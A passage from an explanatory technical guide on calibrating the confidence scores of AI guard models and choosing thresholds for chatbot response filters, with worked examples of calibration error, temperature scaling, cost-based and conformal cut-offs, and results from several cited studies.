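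## Checking whether a confidence score can be believed

An operator can trust a guard model's confidence scores only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, nine in ten of the "unsafe" labels it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are right.

Confidence refers to whichever of the two labels the guard found more likely, so it is never below 0.5.

### Calculating the calibration error by hand

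The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester groups responses by the guard's confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct labels. Suppose a guard labels 1,000 responses and reviewers check them all:

| Average confidence | Responses | Correct labels | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 5 points |
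| 95% | 700 | 560 | 80% | 15 points |

ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = (100 × 0 + 200 × 5 + 700 × 15) / 1,000 = 11.5 points

In general, if group b holds n_b of the N responses:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

This guard is overconfident. In the highest-confidence group, 140 labels are wrong, compared with about 35 for a calibrated guard. If the operator sends only low-confidence labels for review, the reviewers will never see most of the guard's 230 mistakes.

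Real tests usually use 10 or 15 groups of equal width. Small samples tend to make ECE too high. A group with a single response at 90% confidence has a gap of either 10 or 90 points, however good the guard is.

A filter with a low ECE can still miss harmful responses. If 1% of responses are prohibited, a program that labels everything "safe" with 99% confidence has an ECE of zero and catches none of them. In Hu's comparison of moderators, OLMo had the lowest ECE of the ranked models, 12.7%, but missed more than half of the harmful items. Its ECE was 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on benign ones. Llama, which flagged most benign items, had an ECE of 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on benign ones.

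For a response filter, the scores near the threshold matter most. An operator can take 100 responses with an "unsafe" probability between 0.85 and 0.95 and have people label them. If 60 are prohibited, a response scoring about 0.9 has an estimated 60% chance of being prohibited, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 69%.

### Good order, wrong probabilities

A filter can rank responses correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose two prohibited responses score 0.99 and 0.98, and two acceptable ones score 0.97 and 0.96. A threshold of 0.975 sorts all four correctly, but the filter gives the acceptable responses a 96% or 97% chance of being unsafe. In contrast, the program that labels everything "safe" gives probabilities that are right on average, but no threshold can separate the responses because they all get the same score.

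An operator who chooses a threshold by counting errors on a test set only needs scores that reliably rank harmful responses above harmless ones. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability, for example by setting the threshold at 0.9 because one wrongful removal in ten seems tolerable. It also matters when the score decides whether the system blocks a response, shows it or sends it to a reviewer. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniGuard* that overconfident errors let harmful text through automatically, while correct labels with too little confidence send too many responses to review.

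### What tests of guard models have found

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) carried out the first broad audit, testing nine guard models on 12 public datasets. They reported the results in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. MD-Judge had the best average ECE on responses, at 11.4%, about as bad as in the worked example. The other eight models ranged from 17.8% to 28.0%.

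Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their labels a confidence between 90% and 100%, but the paper's appendix lists MD-Judge and two versions of Aegis as not overconfident.

A confident "safe" label deserves as much suspicion as a confident "unsafe" one. On WildGuard's test responses, Llama Guard 3 missed 35.6% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the others. But on responses from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it missed 3.7% and wrongly flagged 35.3%.

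Some of a guard model's confidence has little to do with the response. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a blank space, which cannot be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave these blanks an average "safe" probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones, so it was largely scoring the prompt.

#### Scores stuck at zero or one

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a label. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined one that handles text and images and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, so an operator who moves the threshold would change almost none of the guard's decisions.

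Suppose a guard gives a score of 1 to 90 of 100 prohibited responses and to 50 of 1,000 acceptable ones, and a score of 0 to the rest. Its false positive rate is 5%. No threshold can lower this to 1% and still block anything, because all 140 flagged responses have the same score. Blocking a random fifth of them would meet the 1% target but catch only about 18 prohibited responses. In Na's test, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate.

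Averaging the verdicts from several runs of the reasoning would probably not help much, because when Na repeated the reasoning, two runs on the same text agreed 97.5% of the time. Each run took about 10 seconds.

Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives a score without writing any reasoning. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3%, and adjusting its scores with a single number, called a temperature, reduced this to 1.5%. The guard was still wrong in 17.2% of cases, but its error rate was only 5.5% on the half where it was most confident. The comparison covers only one reasoning guard, so other reasoning guards may have more usable scores.

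#### Scoring the whole response

Most guard models base their score on a single predicted word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard, the guard model presented in *Safety Reconstructed*, instead hides some of the words in a response and measures how well it can restore them, first assuming the response is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It calculates the "unsafe" probability from the difference between the two results. The score therefore draws on many words, but the guard has to process each response several times.

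Across seven datasets, LLaDA-Guard had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.75%, the lowest of 13 guards. Qwen3Guard's largest version ranked texts best, scoring 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with LLaDA-Guard's 0.93, but Qwen3Guard's ECE was 13.84%. The researchers also counted confident errors, meaning wrong labels with a confidence above 90%, as a share of all items. LLaDA-Guard made fewer of these than Qwen3Guard. This count is a useful addition to ECE because a system acts on confident errors without human review.

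LLaDA-Guard's advantage is mostly on prompts. On the three datasets that contain responses, its average ECE was 7.0%, compared with 6.9% for WildGuard and 6.5% for the 5-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian. Calibration alone is therefore little reason to choose LLaDA-Guard over either of them for filtering responses.

LLaDA-Guard's verdicts seem to depend more on the response itself. The researchers paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged as unsafe rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard and by 42 for Qwen3Guard. It did not rise for ShieldGemma, which uses separate instructions for prompts and responses.

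### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is temperature scaling. As described earlier, a guard's "unsafe" probability depends on the gap between its raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe". Temperature scaling divides this gap, d, by a number T before converting it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

A T above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. The table uses 2.7, the temperature Hu fitted for OLMo. In that test, fitting one temperature per model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

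| Gap between raw scores | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

To find T, the operator needs labelled responses that the guard wasn't trained on. A program tries different values of T and keeps the one with the lowest average penalty. The penalty for each response is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the guard assigned to the correct label, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. Suppose 100 responses all have a gap of 4, and 81 of them are unsafe. At T = 1, the penalty is 0.02 for each of the 81 and 4.02 for each of the 19 mistakes, for an average of 0.78. At T = 2.7, the penalties are 0.20 and 1.69, and the average drops to 0.49.

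Scaling keeps the responses in the same order and each score on the same side of 0.5, but it can change decisions at any other fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter removes the response with a gap of 4 before scaling and shows it afterwards. With a threshold of 0.1, it shows the response with a gap of −4 before scaling and removes it afterwards. The operator therefore has to set the threshold after scaling. To keep the same removals, an operator who used 0.9 would have to lower the threshold to about 0.69.

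Scaling the scores cannot make a filter catch more prohibited responses at the same false positive rate, because it changes the score at each operating point but does not change which operating points are available. Scores already tied at zero or one stay tied.

Fitting the temperature on labelled data from a different dataset helps only modestly. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, the set of safe and unsafe lookalikes, and applied it to other datasets. Average ECE on responses fell by at most about 3 points for eight of the nine guards and rose for MD-Judge.

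Temperature scaling works better with data from the same source as the responses being scored, even if there are few examples. On WildGuard's responses, Llama Guard 3 had an expected calibration error of 11.1%. A temperature fitted on XSTest raised it to 13.0%, while one fitted on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data lowered it to 8.6%.

### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The operator runs the guard on a blank input to measure its bias towards each label, then divides each label's probability on a real input by its probability on the blank one.

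In Liu and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 2 gave a blank response a "safe" probability of 99.2%, which leaves 0.8% for "unsafe". If it then gives a real response a 10% chance of being unsafe, the correction divides 0.10 by 0.008 to get 12.5, and 0.90 by 0.992 to get 0.91. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 93% unsafe and 7% safe. The correction keeps the responses in the same order but, unlike temperature scaling, it can reverse a decision at 0.5, so a filter could suddenly start removing far more text.

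The table gives the average ECE on responses for five of the guards that Liu and colleagues tested:

| Guard | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| Aegis Defensive | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% |
| WildGuard | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| MD-Judge | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Contextual calibration helped two of the nine guards on responses and made the other seven worse. It did better on prompts, where it lowered average ECE for five of the six guards tested. Liu and colleagues suggest that a blank input represents a long exchange poorly. For a response filter, fitting a temperature to 100 labelled real responses is safer.

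### When a calibrated score stops being reliable

A guard that is well calibrated on one kind of text may be poorly calibrated on another. When the kind of text changes, the ranking of the guard's scores often remains more reliable than the probabilities.

#### New topics and formats

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained separate models to predict whether a guard's decision was right. They trained on 12 of 13 safety and security datasets and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. The best average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 21%. The same model was still useful for ranking decisions, scoring a correct decision above an incorrect one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Faulkner and colleagues advise against reading such probabilities as estimates of accuracy on live traffic.

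A change of format can harm calibration just as much. Pham and colleagues tested guards on logs of AI agents using tools and on rules written for a particular customer. Every public guard had an ECE above 30 points on at least one of the three test sets. An operator who adds a custom rule to a guard's instructions should therefore recheck the guard's calibration, even if it was good under the original rules.

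Pham and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining a small guard model. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations and agent logs, and penalized the model more for overconfidence than for underconfidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell by an average of 35 points across the three test sets.

Adjusting the scores with old data may help very little when the texts come from a new source. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports an F1 score of 0.178 on an unfamiliar dataset at a threshold of 0.5. Two standard ways of refitting the probabilities on data like the training data raised it only to about 0.22. Using the new texts to choose a separate threshold for each category raised it to 0.603. That figure is optimistic because the thresholds were chosen and tested on the same texts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the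 operator needs labelled texts from the new source.

#### New languages

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each possible answer, comparing English with 13 other languages on tasks that included content safety. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower.

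A fixed confidence threshold can let through more errors in other languages than in English. Du and colleagues set a threshold for each model so that 95% of the English answers above it were right. At the same thresholds, 90.6% were right in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate roughly doubled. The largest mismatch was on safety tasks in Swahili, where confidence exceeded accuracy by 11.6 points more than in English.

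A temperature fitted on English overcorrected and left the models underconfident by 2.1 points. Fitting a separate temperature for each language, with 500 labelled items, reduced ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Ranking answers by confidence also worked less well in Tamil than in English, and adjusting the temperature cannot fix this.

In all 23 comparisons, models scored higher on test items translated by a language model than on human translations of the same items. An operator who uses a language model to translate an English test set into Tamil may therefore overestimate how well a filter works on text written by Tamil speakers.

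#### A new model writing the responses

A guard's confidence scores may become more or less reliable when the chatbot behind it changes. Liu and colleagues tested guards on ten models' responses to prompts designed to get around safety training. One guard had an ECE of 3.0% on responses from Qwen and 30.1% on those from Solar. Each model contributed only 33 to 69 responses, so some of the variation is chance, but the differences are too large to ignore.

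For responses from GPT-4, all nine guards had an ECE of zero. GPT-4 had clearly refused the requests, and clear refusals are easy to label. An operator who tests a guard on such a model learns little about how the guard will behave with a chatbot that complies more often. An operator who changes chatbots therefore needs to check the guard's calibration again on the new model's responses.

#### A different share of prohibited responses

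Probabilities also become wrong when prohibited responses are rarer on the live service than in the data used for calibration, as with the Perspective scores that Jigsaw scaled on a half-toxic dataset. The correction given for those scores works only if the old prevalence was 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, describes a more general one, a shift in the log-odds. If π is the old prevalence and π′ the new one:

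ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(π′ / (1 − π′)) − ln(π / (1 − π))

If prevalence was 10% in the test set and is 1% on the live service, the log-odds shift is −2.4, and a score of 0.95 corresponds to a probability of about 63%. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and here 0.5 should become about 0.08.

The formula assumes that only the prevalence has changed, and that prohibited and acceptable responses each look the same as they did in the test set. If users also bring new topics or languages, the operator has to label live responses again. At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 500 would contain only about five prohibited responses. The operator can label more efficiently by oversampling responses with high scores and reducing the weight of each one in the calculation in proportion to the oversampling.

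## Choosing the threshold

Even when a filter ranks responses well, someone has to choose the score at which it acts. Many guard models use 0.5 by default. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, tried other thresholds for two of them, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, and found that their F1 scores peaked at around 0.1. The best threshold depends heavily on how "best" is defined, and F1 is only one of several options.

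The table shows an invented filter at five thresholds. As in the first example, 100 of 10,000 responses are prohibited, and at a threshold of 0.5 the filter catches 90 of them and removes 198 acceptable ones.

| Threshold | Prohibited responses caught (of 100) | Acceptable responses removed (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 3,960 (40%) |
| 0.3 | 96 | 990 (10%) |
| 0.5 | 90 | 198 (2%) |
| 0.7 | 78 | 50 (0.5%) |
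| 0.9 | 55 | 9 (0.1%) |

Five common methods lead to four different thresholds for this filter:

| Method | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost, if a miss is ten times as bad as a wrongful removal | 0.7 |
| False positive rate of at most 1% | 0.7 |
| Recall of at least 95% | 0.3 |
| Highest Youden index (recall minus false positive rate) | 0.5 |
| Lowest score of any known prohibited response | 0.05 |

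A threshold of 0.05 removes about 80 times as many acceptable responses as a threshold of 0.7.

### The lowest expected cost

Let C_FP be the cost of removing an acceptable response, C_FN the cost of showing a prohibited one, and p the calibrated probability that a particular response is prohibited. Showing the response has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Removal is cheaper when:

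p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Solving for p gives the rule:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a wrongful removal, the filter should remove any response whose probability of being prohibited is above 1/11, or about 0.09. The threshold rises to 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad and falls to about 0.01 if a miss is 100 times as bad. With a threshold of 1/11, about ten out of eleven removals just above the threshold are mistakes. The operator accepts them because missing the one prohibited response would be as bad as all ten wrongful removals.

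If the scores are calibrated, the rule also implies that an existing threshold of t is right for an operator who thinks a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a wrongful removal. The settings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 that Wang and Li suggest for OpenGuardrails would then imply ratios of 2.3, 1 and 0.43. An operator who thinks a miss is more than 2.3 times as bad would need a threshold below 0.3.

A raw score usually isn't a calibrated probability, so in the example the rule gives a threshold of 0.7 rather than 0.09. Of the 160 responses that score between 0.5 and 0.7, 12 (7.5%) are prohibited. That is below 1/11, so the filter should show them. Of the 64 that score between 0.7 and 0.9, 23 (36%) are prohibited, so the filter should remove them. An operator can get the same result without calibrating anything, by adding up the weighted errors at each threshold. If a wrongful removal counts as 1 and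 a prohibited response that gets through counts as 10, the total is lowest at 0.7, where it is 270, compared with 298 at 0.5 and 459 at 0.9.

The probability also has to match the prevalence on the live service. If an operator calibrated the scores on a test set in which half the responses were prohibited, but only 1% of responses on the live service are prohibited, the correction described earlier moves the threshold from 0.09 to 0.91 on the test set's scale. An operator who kept the threshold at 0.09 would be treating a miss as about 990 times as bad as a wrongful removal.

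A rough estimate of how bad a miss is compared with a false block is often enough to choose a threshold, even though nobody knows the exact figure. In the example, 0.7 is the best of the five thresholds if a miss is anywhere between about 1.8 and 12.3 times as bad as a false block, so colleagues who disagree about whether it is three or ten times as bad can still agree on the threshold.

The harm from a filter's mistakes also depends on what the filter does. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), a study of a clinical AI system, points out that an unnecessary warning harms a user less than losing the whole response. A filter that adds a warning can therefore use a lower threshold than one that removes text.

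### Costs and the choice of filter

Costs can also help an operator choose between filters. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu compared six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guard models on seven balanced datasets of about 200 items each. Hu told every general-purpose model to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it alone. The guards used their own formats, and Hu did not test them on the Ethics dataset because its everyday moral questions fall outside their purpose.

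The results are only indirect evidence about response filters, because only one of the seven datasets, BeaverTails, consists entirely of prompts paired with responses. Aegis and ToxiChat include some conversations, and the other four contain user prompts, descriptions of actions or statements about groups.

The table applies Hu's cost formula from earlier, R = (1 − π)FA + πλMiss, at a prevalence (π) of 5%. For example, if the two kinds of error are equally bad (λ = 1), OLMo's cost is 0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × 0.541 = 0.120. The first row shows a service with no filter, which Hu's comparison does not include.

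| Moderator | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 100% | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.120 | 0.364 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.181 | 0.220 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.809 | 0.844 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.063 | 0.218 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.061 | 0.287 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.130 | 0.179 |
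| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.186 | 0.261 |

At this prevalence, OLMo is never the best of the three options: OLMo, Qwen or no filter. OLMo does less total harm than Qwen only until a miss is about 3.7 times as bad as a wrongful removal, and having no filter does less harm than either model until that ratio reaches about 3.9. If the two errors are equally bad, every moderator in the table does more harm than having no filter.

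On average, the dedicated guards flagged fewer benign items than the general-purpose models, but some missed many harmful ones. ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails because its policy covers only four kinds of harm. WildGuard performs best at λ = 10, but its training data and Aegis's each overlapped with one of the test datasets, so both may do worse on new text.

Averages over the datasets also hide large differences. On BeaverTails, the dataset most like what a response filter handles, OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items. Qwen missed 18% but flagged 30% of the harmless ones.

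Hu's conclusion that the choice of model determines the balance between the two errors holds only while the threshold stays fixed. A general-purpose model in this test flags an item when it gives (A) a higher probability than (B), which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. With a lower threshold, OLMo would catch more harmful items but also flag more benign ones. A fairer comparison would give each model the threshold that minimizes the combined harm from its two kinds of error. Hu published the score for every item, so this comparison is possible.

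The wording of the instruction can matter as much as the threshold. When Hu swapped the letters for the two answers, OLMo's false positive rate on Ethics rose from 3% to 73%, and its false negative rate fell from 80% to 2%. The same swap lowered Llama's false positive rate on XSTest from 97% to 33%. An operator who uses a general-purpose model as a filter should therefore finalize the instruction before choosing a threshold, and choose the threshold again if the instruction changes.

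Newer models do much better on an easier test. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested moderators on 1,000 harmful and 300 benign responses. Three of the leading models had very similar detection rates:

| Moderator | Harmful responses caught | Benign responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict mode | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 0.0% |

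Ministral had the highest detection rate, but the differences in detection between the three models are not statistically significant. An operator who chose by detection rate would have picked Ministral, which is the worst of the three at 5% prevalence when misses and false alarms are weighted equally. Its R is 0.068, which is worse than no filter, while Qwen3Guard's is 0.002.

These results probably overstate how well all three models perform. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content. Their benign responses answer benign prompts, so the test doesn't show how often a guard flags a safe answer to a harmful question. Qwen3Guard was prone to that error in the earlier test that paired safe responses with unsafe prompts. A guard that flags none of 300 responses could also still have a false positive rate of up to 1%.

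### Caps and floors

An operator who doesn't want to weigh the two kinds of error against each other can set a limit on one and choose the threshold that minimizes the other within that limit.

A cap on false positives is the easier limit to set, because it requires only examples of acceptable responses, and every service has plenty. It is also easy to explain to customers. But a filter can meet the cap and still catch very few unacceptable responses, as the reasoning guard in Na's test did.

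A minimum recall suits content that an operator must almost never show, such as sexual material involving children. Measuring recall requires a sample of prohibited responses, which are scarcer than permitted ones. If a filter catches 95 of 100 prohibited responses in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall is about 89% to 98%, so it may not meet a 95% minimum.

A floor can also cause many harmless answers to be interrupted. Na's own guard rechecked each answer as it was generated, using a threshold chosen to stop harmful answers early. It interrupted 95.0% of the harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of the harmless ones.

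Sometimes no threshold meets both the recall target and the false positive limit. None of the invented filter's five thresholds gives both 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, so an operator who needs both has to find a better filter.

The limit can also apply to what users see. In the Microsoft experiment, Hu and colleagues set a limit on harmful exposure, the share of all turns in which the user sees a harmful response. Among the arrangements below the limit, they prefer the one with the highest usefulness, the share of turns that end in a safe and relevant answer. Without the limit, maximizing usefulness would mean switching the filter off, because a filter that only blocks can never increase usefulness. Checking only the response was the most useful of the three arrangements that only blocked text. Its harmful exposure was 2.4%, so it would meet a limit of 3% but not 2%.

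### Cut-offs that leave the costs unstated

The Youden index is recall minus the false positive rate. In the invented example, it is highest at a threshold of 0.5, where it equals 0.90 − 0.02, or 0.88. The index requires no estimate of how harmful each kind of error is, and it doesn't depend on how many of the test items are prohibited, which makes it useful for comparing classifiers in research.

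Using the Youden index to set a threshold on a live service fixes how many wrongful removals count as much as one miss, even if the operator never chose that ratio. The index is highest where the sum of the false positive and false negative rates is lowest. Hu's formula gives the same threshold when the two rates have equal weight, which happens when λ = (1 − π)/π. One miss therefore counts as much as 99 wrongful removals at 1% prevalence, and as much as 999 at 0.1%. As prohibited responses become rarer, the operator accepts more wrongful removals for each prohibited response stopped.

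Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 also builds in an unstated trade-off between missing prohibited responses and blocking acceptable ones, and that trade-off depends on the test set. In the invented example, F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.7 on live traffic. On a test set with equal numbers of prohibited and acceptable responses, the same filter's F1 is highest at 0.5. An operator should therefore not simply copy the 0.1 threshold from *SEA-SafeguardBench*.

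A variant called F-beta lets the user state a preference between precision and recall:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

F-beta gives more weight to precision when β is below 1 and to recall when β is above 1. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, the model predicted which queries would end in rejection. With β = 0.12, its precision was 88%, and it made three false positives in the test set. With β between 2 and 4, it found 94% to 99% of the rejections but made more false positives. F-beta is harder to interpret than a cost ratio, because few people could say whether they want a β of 2 or 4.

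The most cautious method puts the cut-off at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the filter catches all of them. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, compared this cut-off with the Youden threshold. They trained three toxicity classifiers and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 benign texts. The counts follow from the precision and recall they report:

| Classifier | Method | Threshold | Harmful texts missed | Benign texts flagged |
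|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Youden | 0.48 | 14 | 6 |
| BERT | Lowest harmful score | 0.13 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | Youden | 0.37 | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | Lowest harmful score | 0.15 | 0 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.80 | 0 | 3 |

For BERT, catching the last 14 harmful texts meant flagging another 53 benign ones. Llama separated harmful texts from benign ones so well that both methods gave the same threshold.

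The cautious cut-off is guaranteed to catch only the examples used to set it. When Kezins and colleagues scored a larger set of 10,000 harmful texts, all three classifiers gave some of them scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below both cut-offs. Llama had caught every harmful text in the small test partly by luck. A classifier that misses none of 100 harmful texts could still miss as many as 3% of harmful texts in general.

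If the cut-off is lowered to cover each new miss, it can only fall as examples are added, and one mislabelled response with a score of 0.002 would make the filter remove almost everything. This method makes sense only when a classifier separates the two kinds of text almost perfectly. The filter then removes few acceptable responses, as with Llama in the small test.

Kezins and colleagues also estimated how much harmful text each classifier would catch beyond their examples. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the classifiers' internal representations of the 10,000 harmful texts and calculated the share above each threshold. At the Youden threshold, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT's estimate rose to 100% at its cautious cut-off, even though some of the known harmful texts scored below it, so these figures are rough estimates, not guarantees about real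 text.

### Making a cap hold for new responses

A threshold that keeps false positives below 1% on one sample may not do so on another. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tuned a system's thresholds to keep refusals of XSTest's safe prompts within a fixed limit, but refusals exceeded that limit on prompts held back from the tuning. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so a few unusual ones can shift the threshold.

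Conformal calibration is a way of setting the cut-off that takes this sampling error into account. It has four steps:

1. Freeze the filter, including any instruction it uses.
2. Score n acceptable responses that played no part in training or tuning it, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the highest tolerable false positive rate, α, and set the cut-off at the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
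4. Remove only responses that score above the cut-off.

With 199 acceptable responses and a 1% limit on wrongful removals, the threshold is the 198th lowest score, because 200 × 0.99 = 198. If a new acceptable response comes from the same source as the 199, its score is equally likely to take any of 200 places in the ranking. Two of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a wrongful removal is 2/200, or 1%. Tied scores can only lower this chance.

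The formula also shows when the sample is too small. With 98 responses and a limit of 1%, the threshold would be the 99th score, which doesn't exist. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 responses, and a limit of 0.01%, which rare prohibited content may require, needs at least 9,999.

The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. With 99 responses, the resulting filter has about a 37% chance of a true false positive rate above 1%, and about a 14% chance of one above 2%. With 2,000 responses, the chance of a rate above 1.5% is about 2%.

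Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested the method on detecting phishing and spam in 39,935 public emails. They set a false positive limit of 1% and used 2,000 legitimate emails to calculate the conformal cut-off. For comparison, they tuned an ordinary threshold on a separate validation set. BERT was trained for the task, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were asked for a probability.

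| Scorer | Distinct scores | False positive rate, ordinary | False positive rate, conformal | Recall, ordinary | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The conformal cut-off met the limit for all three. For Claude, it reduced false positives from 4.0% to 0.8% and recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. Calibration made the cut-off stricter but did not change the ranking, so Claude was no better at recognizing phishing.

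The ordinary threshold's 4.0% is too far above the limit to be chance, because the validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails. The likely cause is tied scores. When a model uses only 11 different scores, many emails share the cut-off score, so it matters whether the filter acts at that score or only above it. A team that counted the ties carefully could probably have found the same cut-off without conformal calibration. BERT, which used 1,176 different scores, gained only a little from conformal calibration.

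Coarse scores also limit what any method can do. When Bista and colleagues relaxed the limit from 1% to 5%, Claude's false positive rate and recall stayed the same because the next available cut-off was still too lenient. They would reject GPT-4o for this use because its recall was only 56.4%. Averaging three runs with some randomness gave GPT-4o 105 distinct scores and raised its recall to 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Temperature scaling did not separate the tied scores.

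The guarantee holds only if future acceptable cases resemble those in the calibration set. When Bista and colleagues set BERT's cut-off on legitimate emails from Enron, an energy company, and tested it on legitimate emails from a different collection, the false positive rate was 2.1%, twice the limit. A chatbot operator could have the same problem after adding a new language or a new kind of customer. Updating the guard model also requires a new calibration.

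For a response filter, the calibration set has to contain only acceptable responses. With 2,000 scores and a limit of 1%, 19 scores lie above the cut-off. If 1% of live responses are prohibited, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 of them. If those 20 stayed in the calibration set and had the highest scores, the cut-off would rise to the lowest of their scores. The filter would then remove hardly any acceptable responses, but it would miss many prohibited ones.

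A limit on the overall false positive rate doesn't protect every topic or group. Suppose 5% of acceptable responses are about wars and massacres. A filter that blocks 10.5% of these and 0.5% of the rest still meets an overall limit of 1%. An operator who wants the limit to hold for this topic needs a separate calibration set for it.

### Separate thresholds for separate categories

A single threshold is rarely right for all kinds of prohibited content, because some kinds do more harm than others. If showing instructions for suicide is 100 times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is about a 1% probability that the response contains such instructions. If showing a mild swear word is only half as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 67%.

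Categories would need different thresholds even if mistakes were equally serious in all of them, because a classifier's scores don't mean the same thing in each. *PGuard* has 29 categories and sets a threshold for each on held-out validation data, with separate values for prompts and responses. In one version of the filter, the threshold for drug crimes is 0.35 for prompts and 0.96 for responses. For threats and intimidation, it is 0.10 for prompts and 0.90 for responses.

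These numbers partly reflect how one classifier distributes its scores, so they do not show that the developers consider threats in responses unimportant. Two other versions of *PGuard*, built on the same language model, use 0.45 and 0.51 for threats in responses instead of 0.90. An operator who switches to another version therefore cannot keep the old thresholds, even though the categories have the same names.

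The social network Bluesky also uses separate thresholds, according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026). It labels an image as self-harm when a commercial classifier gives it a score of at least 0.96, and as pornography when its sexual activity score is at least 0.90. The higher threshold for self-harm doesn't necessarily make that rule more lenient, because the two scores come from different parts of the classifier.

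When each category has its own threshold, false positives add up. *PGuard* flags text when any category reaches its threshold. If each of the 29 categories wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of acceptable responses, the filter would wrongly flag 2.9% overall. To guarantee a total of at most 1%, an operator who split the limit equally would have to keep each category at or below about 0.034%. To confirm that rate for a single category, the operator would have to test around 8,700 acceptable responses and find none wrongly flagged.

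An operator can divide the limit unequally, for example by allowing 0.5% for self-harm, 0.3% for weapons and 0.2% for everything else, so that most of the wrongful removals happen where a miss would do the most damage. Twenty labelled examples are too few to set a threshold reliably, so rare categories can share one if mistakes in them do similar harm and the classifier's scores for them are comparable.

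## Combining triggers and removing text as it streams

A response filter often combines several triggers, such as a word list, a toxicity score and a guard model, each with its own threshold. The operator has to decide how many must fire before the filter removes a response. If the service displays text as the model generates it, the operator also has to decide when to run the checks, because by the end the user has already read most of the response.

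### Any trigger, several triggers or a second check

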